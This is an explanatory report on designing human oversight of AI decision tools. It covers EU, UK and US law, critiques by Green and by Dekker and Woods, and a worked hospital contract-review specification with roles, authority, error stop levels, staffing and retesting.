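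### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
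- stop the system.

A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

For the hospital's recruiters, this would mean at least an interface that lets them disagree with the tool, and training on its known errors. But Article 14 does not require a person to make every decision, and it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias doesn't guarantee resisting it. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

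None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment to the Act that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in products. The hospital's recruiting tool is in the first group, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

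### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards.

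An organization can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, gives them access to a human, and lets them comment and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, calls the change a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

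Whether the rules apply then depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on March 31, 2026. The law firm Wiggin says the draft interprets "decision" broadly, so an organization can't avoid the rules just by calling an outcome a recommendation. According to a commentary from the legal directory Chambers, the ICO's position is that involvement must be active and genuine, and that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

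The hospital could put two of these conditions in a written policy: the recruiter may change any recommendation, and nobody sends a rejection until the recruiter has acted. To show that the recruiter's involvement is active and genuine, the hospital would need evidence of how recruiters work on an ordinary afternoon with 200 applications waiting, such as how often they catch planted errors.

Many employers would struggle to provide meaningful human involvement. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and, according to A&O Shearman, found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

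One advantage of the British approach is that it gives employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. Where the law prohibits automated decisions, an employer has a strong incentive to add a reviewer who clicks "agree" and then claim that a person decided. In Britain, the employer can more easily admit that the decision is automated and offer the safeguards. Some incentive to pretend remains, because an employer that claims meaningful human involvement doesn't have to offer those safeguards.

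### Denials that only a clinician may issue

Some American states let health insurers automate approvals but require a clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity (whether the patient needs the treatment).

Under California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. That clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The tool must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and insurers must periodically review its performance.

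The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer denies a claim or directly denies advance approval for a treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after June 30, 2026.

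Arizona's enacted law does not mention AI. An earlier version would have banned using AI to deny any claim that called for medical judgment. The final version also covers a director who relies solely on a nurse or an outside contractor, but it lets an AI tool recommend a denial. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) describes the law as stopping insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description, but a director who reads the AI's recommendation and glances at one page of the patient's record might argue that this is not relying "solely" on AI. That argument is harder to make under California's law, which lists what the clinician must consider.

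Neither law limits how many denials one doctor may issue in an hour. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, a doctor signed off on every denial without having time to exercise judgment.

Another Arizona law removed the requirement that the medical director sign a written denial of advance approval, but insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. A record of which documents the director opened, and for how long, would be better evidence of a real review than a signature. State laws like these generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so they leave out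 many patients.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on government use of algorithms, argues that most rules of this kind are based on a mistaken view of how well people can oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. All of them relied on people to recognize bad recommendations and correct them. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly can't do this, even with explanations or training.

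Green thinks the rules are harmful as well as useless, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody would trust on its own. A vendor can answer complaints about accuracy by saying that the tool only advises. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker who accepted the advice, even though senior officials chose the tool and set the caseload.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a judge's use of a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the report included written warnings about its limits. The court relied on judges to give the score the right weight, without evidence that the warnings would help them do so.

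Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to justify using any algorithm in the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and could reject them. A benefits agency could test its oversight by planting wrong recommendations among past claims. If its caseworkers accepted most of the wrong recommendations, the agency could not count their review as a safeguard.

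Green's proposal would leave an agency free to show that its staff can learn to oversee a tool. The proposal is therefore hardly weakened by the reply that Green is too pessimistic because staff who get feedback might learn to do this better than most experiments suggest. The review by Berger and colleagues supports that reply.

Delay is a more serious problem. The Los Angeles caseworkers got about half of their difficult questions wrong without a chatbot, and a year spent proving that the chatbot helps would be another year of those errors. Agencies also have an interest in favorable results, and a small pilot like the one for asylum summaries can leave the main question unanswered. An independent evaluator and a limited trial would help with both problems, although neither is free. Green's approach makes most sense for decisions that can take away someone's income, medical care or liberty,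 and would be excessive for a tool that sorts incoming mail.

### Reasons for a human decision-maker besides accuracy

Green's evidence is mainly about whether people correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people can have other roles in a decision, such as giving reasons, treating the person affected with dignity and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role, because catching errors requires different skills and information from hearing a complaint.

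Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision and face consequences for it. Having such a person can be valuable even if they are no more accurate than the tool. But it is unfair to hold a hospital recruiter responsible for rejecting 200 applications in an afternoon if the hospital allowed no time to read them. The manager who designed the process should then be held responsible.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. Recipients must be able to present their case orally to an impartial decision-maker, who must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. A hearing can improve accuracy, because the person affected may know something that isn't in the documents. For example, a nurse whose application shows a two-year gap could explain that she was caring for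 a parent.

A reviewer who only clicks "agree" provides none of this. It could therefore be better to automate routine decisions openly and have people focus on contested refusals, but most refusals aren't contested. KFF, a health-policy research organization, found that patients and providers appealed only 11.7% of private Medicare plans' denials of advance approval in 2023, but that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal the stronger cases, so the success rate would be lower if everyone appealed. Even so, many wrong denials must have gone unchallenged, which is a good reason to require a clinician to review a denial before the patient receives it.

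## Writing a specification of steps, roles and authority

Suppose the hospital's contracts policy has one sentence about its AI tool: "A human is in the loop." The hospital could comply by having a lawyer read every contract, having an assistant click "confirm" on a summary, or sending a manager a weekly chart of approvals. These arrangements would catch very different numbers of errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields, each of which uses it differently. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, they authorize the most serious actions, and in machine learning, they give feedback that can help train the model. A useful policy therefore has to specify which person is involved, at which step, what they see, and what they can do.

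### What happens if nobody acts

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a gate if the process would not produce an outcome without them, and a switch if it would but the person could stop or change that outcome.

Approval and veto are neighboring levels on the ten-level scale of automation, but they have opposite results when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the contracts officer is ill on Friday. If the officer must approve each contract, Friday's contracts wait until Monday. If the officer instead has a veto and must use it by 5 p.m., the hospital approves all of them unread.

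Requiring a person to approve every case is not always safer. Baum and Laux point out that this person may approve cases without thinking, and that someone with the training and power to intervene may offer better protection. They also distinguish people who form their own judgment from people who rely on the system to form it, such as an officer who reads only the AI's summary.

Reviewers also need the power to make changes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, gives a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

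Besides information and power, reviewers need self-control and suitable intentions, according to research cited in *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). A tired reviewer, or one whose bonus depends on fast approvals, may review poorly even with the right documents and full authority.

### The fields for each step

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, tells organizations to record how much human involvement a decision has and at what stage. A working specification needs more detail than that. The hospital should fill in these fields for each of the four steps:

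| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Input | Every document or result the performer needs before starting |
| Output | The permitted results, including "not found" and "disputed" |
| Standard applied | The rule or policy, with its version |
| Performer | The person or system that first does the step |
| Checker | The role that tests the result |
| Material to open | What the checker must read besides the output |
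| Time allowed | Minutes per case, and the most cases per shift |
| Escalation rule | Which cases go to someone else, to whom, and by when |
| Record kept | The original output, each change, who made it and why |
| Error measure | What the hospital counts, how often, and the level at which work stops |

Some indirect evidence supports starting with inputs and outputs. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch environmental law into executable rules, such as those that determine whether someone planning a wind turbine must notify the authorities. Graus compared the results with 95 sets of rules that the Dutch government already uses. When the model was told which inputs and outputs the rules should have, the structure of its rules was 37% to 54% more similar to that of the official rules.

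But on average, the generated rules matched the official results in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Graus had turned off the model's reasoning, so current systems may do much better. Even so, if the hospital uses a model to turn its policy into rules, it should first test those rules on contracts with known results.

Official guidance covers many of the same fields. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes documented roles, a tie-breaker for disagreements, a maximum workload per shift, a record of every override, and measures such as the error detection rate. It also suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%.

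The checklist has two gaps. It requires institutions to measure errors and report them to management, but not to set an error level at which work must stop. Without such a level, a manager can watch the error rate rise for months and do nothing. It also requires that every decision be traceable to its grounds, but doesn't specify which documents a reviewer must open.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer template, which describes the task and its oversight separately, then covers how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The paper applies the template to four uses of AI, including a system that scores recorded job interviews. Writing down the roles in that example revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of the two official overseers was responsible for what.

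The completed interview example is still too vague to run a department with. It lists lack of time as a risk but doesn't set how much time to spend on each applicant, and it leaves each overseer to decide when to intervene.

### Six kinds of authority

"Authority" can mean at least six different powers. The hospital might assign them like this:

| Power | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a field | Change the recorded cap from $500,000 to $2 million | Contracts assistant |
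| Return a case | Send back a file because a schedule is missing | Anyone handling the case |
| Override a recommendation | Reject a proposal to approve | Contracts officer |
| Settle a case | Sign, ask the supplier for changes, or refuse | Contracts officer, up to a set value |
| Halt the system | Stop the AI tool from processing more contracts | Anyone handling a case, but only the contracts manager can restart it |
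| Change the standard or the AI's instructions | Lower the minimum cap, or reword a question to the tool | Senior lawyer for the standard, contracts manager for the instructions |

Overriding and settling are easy to confuse because the same person often does both. But for a very large contract, the officer might have the authority to reject a recommendation to approve it, while only the board can sign it.

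One person should not hold all six powers. An officer under pressure to sign a contract with a $500,000 cap could lower the hospital's minimum to $400,000, and the contract would then appear compliant in the records. A manager who writes the AI's instructions and also grades the sample of its work has a reason to grade it generously.

A small hospital may not have enough staff to give each power to a different person. At a minimum, the person who settles cases should not be able to change the standard, and the person who runs the tool should not grade its errors. Baum and Laux suggest a similar compromise when a front-line worker has to both run a process and oversee it, which is to have somebody independent review the overall pattern of results.

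More people should be able to halt the system, because a needless halt usually delays work by only a few hours. The EDPS checklist calls for a way to "stop the line" without fear of reprisal. In the interview example by Gaube and colleagues, the hiring manager can ignore the AI's score for one applicant, but only a technician or compliance officer can stop the system. In their air traffic example, the controllers can disable a faulty system. Contract review is less urgent than air traffic control, but the assistant who opens the documents every day will probably be the first to notice that the tool has gone wrong.

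Someone also has to answer for each error by explaining it and making sure somebody fixes the cause. An AI tool can't do this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for running AI agents, warns that "technical architecture cannot manufacture accountability that the organization has not assigned."

In a notice for an event on human oversight, the EDPS observes that people at the end of an automated process are often blamed for its poor outcomes. The contracts assistant should be accountable for any value they confirm without opening the source, but if they miss something because their workload was impossible, the responsibility should fall on whoever set that workload.

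### The hospital's completed specification

This specification uses the hospital's three-part rule. The times and stop levels are examples, and a real hospital would set its own after a trial.

| Field | Extraction | Comparison | Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Contract, schedules and all amendments | The three checked facts | Comparison results, and a note on what the supplier does and has already refused | Recommendation and full file |
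| Output | Cap, notice period and data-protection clause, each with a link, "not found" or "disputed" | Pass, fail, missing or disputed for each item | Approve, renegotiate or refuse, with reasons | Signature, request to supplier, or refusal |
| Standard applied | List of three items, using the terms in force | Cap at least $1 million, notice at most 60 days, clause present | Policy on exceptions | Signing policy |
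| Performer | AI tool | Ordinary software | Lawyer | Contracts officer |
| Checker | Contracts assistant | Lawyer | Contracts officer | Senior lawyer |
| Material to open | Linked sentences and register of amendments, plus every document in full if an item is "not found" | The rule and the three facts | Comparison results and quoted clauses | Full file, before signing for exceptions and afterward for 20 other cases a month |
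| Time allowed for the check | 3 minutes, or 20 if an item is "not found" | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Most checks per person per shift | 100, fewer if many take 20 minutes | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Escalation rule | Doubt about which terms are in force: senior lawyer, within two working days | Wording that doesn't fit the rule: senior lawyer, within two working days | Case outside the policy: senior lawyer, within two working days | Officer and senior lawyer disagree: general counsel, within five working days |
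| Record kept | Tool version, original value, corrections and reasons | Rule version and results | Reasons, citing clauses | Outcome, reasons and any override |
| Error measure and stop level | Contracts with a wrong fact after checking, in a monthly sample of 60: stop at 3 | Wrong results on 30 test files: stop at 1 | Different proposals in 20 blind second opinions: pause at 8 and clarify the policy | Approvals that break the signing policy: stop at 1 |
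| Who answers for errors | Assistant for confirmed facts, contracts manager for the tool | Contracts manager for the software, senior lawyer for the rule | Lawyer | Contracts officer |

The stop levels differ because the steps fail in different ways. One wrong comparison is enough reason to stop using ordinary software, but the hospital should expect some disagreement about recommendations.

For extraction, suppose the work stops if at least three contracts in a sample of 60 contain a wrong fact. This rule would rarely stop the work if 1% of all contracts contained a wrong fact, and would stop it about 95% of the time if 10% did. At 5%, it would stop the work only a little more than half the time, so a hospital that can't tolerate 5% needs a larger sample.

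No step is approved by default. If a deadline passes without an answer, the case stays where it is and the contracts manager gets an alert.

### A disputed amendment

In the example contract, an amendment raises the cap from $500,000 to $2 million. Suppose the copy on file has the hospital's signature but not the supplier's.

The AI tool records a $2 million cap with a link to the amendment, a 30-day notice period with a link to the contract, and "not found" for the clause. The contracts assistant opens both links, then spends 20 minutes reading the documents, confirming that the clause is missing and noticing the missing signature.

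The assistant may correct a field but may not decide whether an amendment is binding. They mark the cap as "disputed", record both figures and send the question to the senior lawyer. The software then reports the cap as disputed, the notice period as a pass and the clause as missing. Nobody can propose approval while an item is disputed.

The senior lawyer asks the supplier for a signed copy. The supplier replies that its sales director agreed to the higher cap by phone but never signed anything. The senior lawyer decides that the hospital shouldn't rely on the amendment. She enters $500,000 as the cap, gives the reason, and returns the case to the comparison step, where the cap now fails.

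The lawyer who writes the recommendation proposes renegotiating to get a signed amendment for the $2 million cap and a new data-protection clause. The contracts officer checks the proposal against the comparison results and the quoted clauses, agrees, and sends both requests to the supplier.

Without the escalation rule, the assistant might have accepted $2 million because the link led to the right sentence. The contract would still have gone back because of the missing clause. But once the supplier added it, all three items would have passed, and the hospital could have signed a contract with a cap it might not be able to enforce.

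### Checking the staffing

A specification is only realistic if the hospital has enough people to follow it. In an opinion column for Business Today, a partner at KPMG India warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. At three minutes each, 50 cases take two and a half hours. For 500 cases:

500 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

A purchasing group that serves many hospitals might receive 500 contracts a day, though a single hospital is unlikely to. If each assistant can do five hours of careful checking in a shift, the group needs five assistants. With only two, each contract would get 72 seconds.

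Even five is too few if some contracts take longer. Suppose 50 of the 500 have an item marked "not found" and need the 20-minute check:

(450 × 3) + (50 × 20) = 2,350 minutes ≈ 39 hours

The group would then need eight assistants, plus cover for holidays and illness. If another 25 cases a day went to the senior lawyer for 15 minutes each, they would take more than six hours, most of that lawyer's day.

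*The Agent Operating System* treats reviewers' availability, expertise and response time as resources to schedule, much as a computer schedules its memory. A group with too few reviewers can hire more, accept a backlog, or check only a sample of the low-risk contracts and openly record that nobody checked the rest. It should not keep "three minutes" in the specification while giving each assistant 250 contracts a day.

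### Choosing who performs each step

The hospital can choose a performer for each step by following this procedure, within whatever limits the law sets on delegation:

1. Describe the worst likely error at the step and estimate what it would cost.
2. Work out whether anyone would see the error later, given what the later checkers open.
3. Find out whether the hospital could undo the result, and until when.
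4. Measure the options on the hospital's own documents, including the AI alone, a person alone and the two working together.
5. Choose the cheapest option whose measured errors the hospital can tolerate.

If an error would do serious harm and be hard to notice and undo, a person should have to act before the result takes effect. If it would do little harm and be easy to notice and undo, the AI can go ahead and people can check a sample of its work.

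One step can have both kinds of error. If the tool reports that the data-protection clause is missing when it is in Schedule 4, the supplier will probably point it out, and the hospital will have lost a few days. But if the tool quotes a sentence that mentions data protection without imposing any duty, the comparison will show a pass and nobody will have a reason to look again. The assistant therefore has to read the quoted clause every time. The hospital could shorten the 20-minute search for missing clauses if its own tests show that the tool rarely overlooks one.

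Ordinary software does the comparison because the tests are simple, and a lawyer makes the recommendation because it often depends on facts outside the contract. The hospital could give the lawyer an AI draft, but only if a trial shows that doing so improves final outcomes.

The decision needs a person because a signed contract is hard to undo, but the hospital can make it somewhat easier. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that people be able to undo the effects of an intervention in an AI system. To apply the same principle to contracts, the hospital could hold signed contracts for a day before sending them, or negotiate a right to cancel in the first month.

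Human checks can't make up for a bad tool. The EDPS checklist says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into use until its developers have dealt with the risks.

### A system for merger due diligence

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that already has many of these features. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS are developing it with the law firm GÖRG to help with due diligence, in which a buyer's lawyers examine a company's documents before a merger or acquisition.

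LEXI works in three stages:

1. **Sorting.** A language model assigns each document to one or more of 72 types, such as a particular kind of employment or financing document. Lawyers can accept, change or reject the label.
2. **Extraction.** Each type has its own list of questions. The model labels each answer as exact, inferred or not found, and quotes the source. Software then looks for the quotation in the document and highlights it only if it is there. A lawyer confirms or corrects the answer and can add a recommendation.
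3. **Reporting.** Lawyers assign the risk ratings. The model drafts the report from reviewed findings only, and has instructions not to reassess the lawyers' ratings or recommendations. Lawyers then edit the draft.

The strongest part of the design is that an unreviewed answer can't serve as a fact in the report. By Baum and Laux's test, the lawyer who reviews extractions is a gate. The sorting stage is looser, because LEXI can apply a label directly if only one seems to fit clearly. If LEXI confidently applies the wrong label, the document could get the wrong list of questions, and a lawyer checking the answers wouldn't see the questions the model never received.

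LEXI also can't yet match amendments to the agreements they change, so a lawyer using it could still accept an outdated figure like the $500,000 cap. Its developers plan to add amendment matching.

The evidence for LEXI is limited. An expert checked 41 extracted answers and found all of them correct, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. The expert did not compare the source quotations. Nobody has formally tested the reporting stage or measured how much time the system saves. The paper gives no time allowance for reviewers, no escalation rule and no error level at which lawyers should stop using the system, so a firm adopting LEXI would have to specify these itself.

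### Retesting after a change

Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting stage on documents from two real German transactions, one with 76 documents and the other with 73. The table shows how often the model's first label matched the expert's, with the model's reasoning turned on or off.

| Model | Reasoning | First transaction | Second transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 84.2% | 90.4% |
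| GPT-5.4 | On | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 88.8% | 95.2% |

With reasoning off, the two models were equally accurate on the first transaction but 14 points apart on the second. A firm that tested them only on the first might have switched to the cheaper model and seen accuracy fall on its next deal. Changing one setting on GPT-5.4 raised accuracy by 14 points on one transaction and 5 on the other. The samples are small, but they show why an old test result may not apply after a change.

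The hospital should decide in advance what each change requires:

| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The model or its settings | Extraction on contracts with known answers, and how many of the new model's errors the assistant catches |
| The AI's instructions | The same, including items the tool used to get right |
| The documents, such as a new supplier template or poorer scans | Extraction and any confidence threshold, on a sample of the new documents |
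| The hospital's rule | The comparison software, on cases just above and below each limit |
| The staff, caseload or screen layout | The whole workflow |

People need retesting when the model changes because they learn where a particular tool tends to go wrong. If the old model often misread tables, the assistant will have learned to check tables and may not notice that a new model tends to miss schedules. The EDPS checklist recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

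The hospital's agreement with the tool's vendor should require notice of new versions so that the hospital knows when to retest. The hospital should keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Each retest also needs some new contracts. If the contracts manager keeps adjusting the instructions until the tool passes the same 60 files, the tool's score on those files will no longer reliably predict how well it reviews other contracts.

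### Dekker and Woods's objection

The allocation procedure partly resembles the old method of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which many researchers reject. These MABA-MABA lists go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such lists can't improve how people and machines work together. Automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't hand over one task and expect the others to stay the same. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

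The hospital's specification is open to this objection. Before the hospital had the tool, the contracts assistant read each contract from beginning to end to find three items, and might also have noticed a large fee for early termination. Now the assistant usually opens three links instead. Noticing unusual clauses was never an official task, so the hospital didn't assign it to anyone, and no one does it now.

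The work that remains can also become harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". An assistant who seldom reads a whole contract gets less practice at it, but still has to read one whenever the tool reports a missing clause. The column in Business Today raises a related problem for hiring, since organizations often automate the junior work that used to train reviewers.

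Two additions to the specification would answer much of the objection. The first is **return loops**, which let anyone handling a case send it back to a particular step with a reason. After a correction, the case goes through all the later steps again, as the disputed amendment did. If the officer keeps returning contracts because of unusual fees, the hospital will learn that somebody needs to check for such fees, and can add a fourth question or a full reading.

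The second is a **trial of the whole workflow**. The hospital would have its own staff process contracts with known outcomes, at the normal caseload, with and without the tool. Some contracts should contain problems that aren't on the list, such as the termination fee. The hospital would then compare final errors and total time, including escalations and returns. Unlike measuring the assistant and the tool separately, this would test how people work once the tool is there, which is what Dekker and Woods care about.

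Even with these additions, a month-long trial can't detect slower changes, such as the assistant becoming worse at reading contracts over three years. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the system's help. The hospital could do this by giving the assistant a few contracts each month with the tool switched off and comparing the results with those from the original trial.
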